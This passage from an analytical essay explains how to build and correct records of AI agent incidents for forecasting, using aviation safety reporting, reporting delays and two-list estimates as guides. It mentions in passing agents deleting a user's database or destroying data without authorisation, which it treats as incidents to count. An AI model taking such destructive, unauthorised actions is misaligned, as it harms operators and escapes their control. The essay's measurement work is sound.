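A common vocabulary makes descriptions of incidents consistent, but it does not correct imbalances in which incidents are recorded. VERIS, which the telecoms company Verizon created for describing security incidents, has fields for who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and what harm resulted. It also records the date of an incident separately from the time the victim took to discover it. Unlike EPSS, VERIS makes no predictions, so it has no accuracy score. In a public database of breaches that uses VERIS, health-care organisations account for a large share of the entries, partly because US law requires them to disclose large breaches.

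Aviation has the longest experience with the problem. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report unsafe events. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, offers them limited immunity if they report within ten days. The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It has produced more than 7,400 safety alerts about problems such as confusing runway markings and errors on charts.

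Yet the FAA warns that ASRS reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". People may not know about the system, may not think an event serious enough to report, or may report mainly to protect themselves. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports. The FAA's *Business Rules* add that less than 20% of submitted reports enter the database, and that reports of accidents go to investigators instead.

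The yearly totals show the danger of ignoring this advice. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, not because flying had become safer.

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that no later calculation can turn such reports into valid safety statistics because they are a nonprobability sample, meaning that nobody knows how likely each event was to be included. It also explains that fatal accidents are so rare that their rate changes too slowly to show whether a safety measure is working, so analysts study minor incidents instead. But nobody had shown that changes in the rate of minor incidents predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. Forecasts about agents could have the same problem if they use demonstrations and near-misses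 to predict serious losses.

NASA tried to get better figures by asking pilots how many unsafe events they had experienced. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports the National Academies' conclusion that the survey should not be used to measure rates or trends. The Academies found that its questions combined events from very different parts of the industry. Many answers were implausibly high, and pilots rounded a disproportionate number of them to end in zero or five. Asking companies to remember how often their agents misbehaved would probably produce similarly unreliable data.

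### Correcting for late reports

Incidents can take anywhere from less than a day to several months to become public. Lemkin announced the loss of his database at once, but Anthropic did not disclose its January break-in until September. The most recent period in any record is therefore the least complete, so agents will seem to have become safer even if they have not.

Garrity deals with this by marking the parts of the chart that will probably grow as more evidence of exploitation arrives. A forecaster can go further and estimate the growth from older periods. In this invented record, each row covers incidents that occurred in one quarter, and the columns show how many had been published some time after the quarter ended:

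| Incidents in | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January–March 2027 | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| April–June 2027 | 24 | 38 | 48 |
| January–March 2028 | 30 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

For both 2027 quarters, half of the records that existed after a year had arrived within three months. If that pattern holds, the 30 records for early 2028 will grow to about 60. Without this correction, incidents would appear to have fallen by a quarter from the 40 recorded for early 2027, but the corrected estimate is 50% higher than that 40.

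The estimate could be wrong if the pattern of delays changes. If a new law made companies report faster, so that 75% of the records arrived within three months, the right estimate would be 40 and the apparent increase would disappear. Delays can also lengthen. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum described backlogs in publishing records, because people still have to review what AI finds. A forecaster should therefore re-estimate the pattern every quarter and give a range.

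Rapid growth in CVE publication also distorts measures of how quickly attackers exploit flaws. Garrity reports that the median time from a CVE record's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Attackers may well have become faster, but the median would fall even if they treated each flaw exactly as before, because a larger share of the flaws available to attack is new.

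Correcting for delay adds only incidents that will eventually be published. Those that remain secret need a different method.

### Estimating unseen incidents from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method can estimate the number of incidents, using two lists of incidents as the two catches.

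Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 15 appear on both. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first list caught 15 out of 50, or 30%, of them. Its 60 entries are then 30% of the total, which is 200:

**60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200**

The two lists contain 95 different incidents between them, so about 105 of the estimated 200 are on neither. Because of chance alone, the total could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 130 to 260.

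The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Famous cases break this assumption, because every editor has heard of them. Suppose 12 of the 15 shared incidents were so widely reported that both lists were certain to include them. That leaves 48 less famous incidents on the first list and 38 on the second, with only three on both. The same calculation then gives 608, or 620 with the famous cases added back, which is more than triple the original estimate from the same two lists. The new estimate is also much less precise, because it depends on only three shared entries.

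Copying between lists, like fame, increases their overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Some of the overlap between the Agent Incident Registry and the AI Incident Database comes from copying. Other problems reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. A list based on English newspapers and one based on Japanese newspapers would share few incidents, however complete each was. Failing to recognise two descriptions of the same event also reduces the overlap. Missing five of the 15 matches in the example would raise the estimate from 200 to 300.

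Researchers can reduce these errors by estimating famous and obscure incidents separately, or by adding a third list from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims. They still cannot estimate the number of incidents that had no chance of reaching any list, such as those recorded only in a confidential government report or thefts that the victims never noticed.

### A specification

A record that supported all three forecasts would need seven things. The costs are rough judgements:

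| Item | Who could supply it | Cost | Which forecast fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed counting unit | The record's editors | Low, apart from disputed cases | All three |
| Separate dates for event and disclosure | Vendors, victims and researchers | Low for new cases, often impossible for old ones | Number of incidents |
| Exposure data | Vendors of hosted agents, and companies that run their own | Low to compile, but commercially sensitive | Number of incidents, and risk to one deployment |
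| Independent double labelling | Two trained analysts, with a third for disagreements | Moderate | Any forecast for one type of incident |
| Dated snapshots | The editors | Very low | Number of records, and any correction for delay |
| A correction log | The editors, with help from vendors | Low but continuous | Any comparison between years |
| Audits of unreported cases | Independent auditors with access to logs | High | Number of incidents, and risk to one deployment |

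The counting unit could be one connected series of actions by an agent that harms one operator, with the number of other victims in a separate field. NASA similarly combines several reports of the same event into one record. Without a written rule, two correct counts can differ. For example, VulnCheck's 884 additions in 2025 equal about 1.8% of that year's CVE records, but VulnCheck also says that only about 1% of the year's new CVEs had been exploited by December, because the 1.8% figure includes attacks on older flaws.

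An entry should have at least four dates: when the incident began, when someone discovered it, when it became public and when it entered the record. The gaps between these dates can change without warning. Since 26 October 2026, according to Cornelißen, the curl project has taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. These flaws now become public before they have a fix or a CVE number, while the flaw described at the start became public with its fix.

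Exposure needs a unit as well. Aviation normally uses departures, passenger departures or flight hours. For agents, the choice between runs and actions can reverse a comparison:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Actions per run | 1 | 100 |
| Incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents per million runs | 10 | 100 |
| Incidents per million actions | 10 | 1 |

The agent with long tasks has ten times the other agent's incident rate per run but a tenth of its rate per action. Vendors should therefore report the number of both runs and actions, separately for agents that can only read data and those that can change it. They already measure use for billing, so the main obstacle is that the figures are commercially sensitive. An independent body could collect them and publish only totals or ranges. Nobody has a full count for open-source agents, and a survey of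 companies may be the best substitute.

Double labelling works only if neither analyst can see the other's labels. At half an hour per entry, a second set of labels for 500 entries would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work. NASA has two analysts screen each of its reports within five working days, so a first check by two people is feasible even for a very large collection. The editors should publish how often the analysts agreed on each field.

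A snapshot is a complete copy of the record as it stood on a given day. Without one, nobody can rebuild the delay table above or check what a forecaster could have known at the time. The correction log should give the old value, the new value, the date and the reason for every change, so that analysts don't mistake relabelling for a rise in incidents. Confidentiality limits how much of the record can be preserved. NASA destroys the original reports to protect the people who wrote them, so later analysts can't recover details that its staff removed.

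Audits are the most expensive item because they have to count incidents that nobody published. Auditors would choose deployments at random, search all their logs for a fixed period, and check how many of the incidents they found were already in the public record. A small audit would give only a rough estimate. If auditors found 20 incidents, two of them public, the published share would be about 10%, but anything from 1% to 32% would be plausible. With 200 incidents, 20 of them public, the range would narrow to about 6–15%. At 20 incidents per million runs, auditors would need to search ten million runs to find 200.

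Software would have to do most of that searching, with people checking what it flagged and a random sample of what it did not. Anthropic's scan of its own transcripts shows that a large developer can search on this scale. Aviation offers a partial model, since some airlines analyse flight recorder data from all their properly equipped aircraft and so do not depend on who chooses to report. The National Research Council notes that these data do not reveal what the pilot intended. An agent's logs do not reveal what the agent intended either.

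The editors of an existing collection could start on five of the seven items without anyone's permission. The other two, exposure data and audits, need vendors' cooperation or a law that requires more than the brief incident summaries described earlier. Until then, a well-run record could support forecasts of its own growth, but not of how many incidents will occur or who will suffer them.

### A question the record could settle

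With all seven items in place from July 2027, a forecaster could give a probability for this question:

**Will AI coding agents destroy data without authorisation less often, per million runs, in the second half of 2028 than in the second half of 2027?**

The rules for settling it would be:

- **Incident:** An agent deletes or overwrites data that its operator had not asked it to remove, and the data is unavailable for at least an hour. A later recovery does not cancel the incident. Two analysts must agree on the label, or a third must decide.
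- **Period:** The date of the event determines which half-year it belongs to, whenever it became public.
- **Exposure:** The same group of vendors reports the number of runs in both periods, counting only agents with permission to change data. Only incidents involving those vendors' agents count.
- **Snapshots:** The count for 2027 comes from the copy of 30 June 2028, and the count for 2028 from the copy of 30 June 2029. Each period then has six months for late reports to arrive.
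- **Published share:** An audit of each period, using the same method and the same snapshot, estimates what share of incidents had become public.
- **Cancellation:** The question has no answer if either audit finds fewer than 100 incidents, because the published share would then be too uncertain.

The rate for each period is the number of records divided by the published share and by the number of runs in millions. In the invented example, the rate would be 20 ÷ 0.10 ÷ 10 = 20 incidents per million runs in the first period and 60 ÷ 0.20 ÷ 30 = 10 in the second. The answer would be yes, although a forecaster who had seen only the number of records would probably have predicted no.
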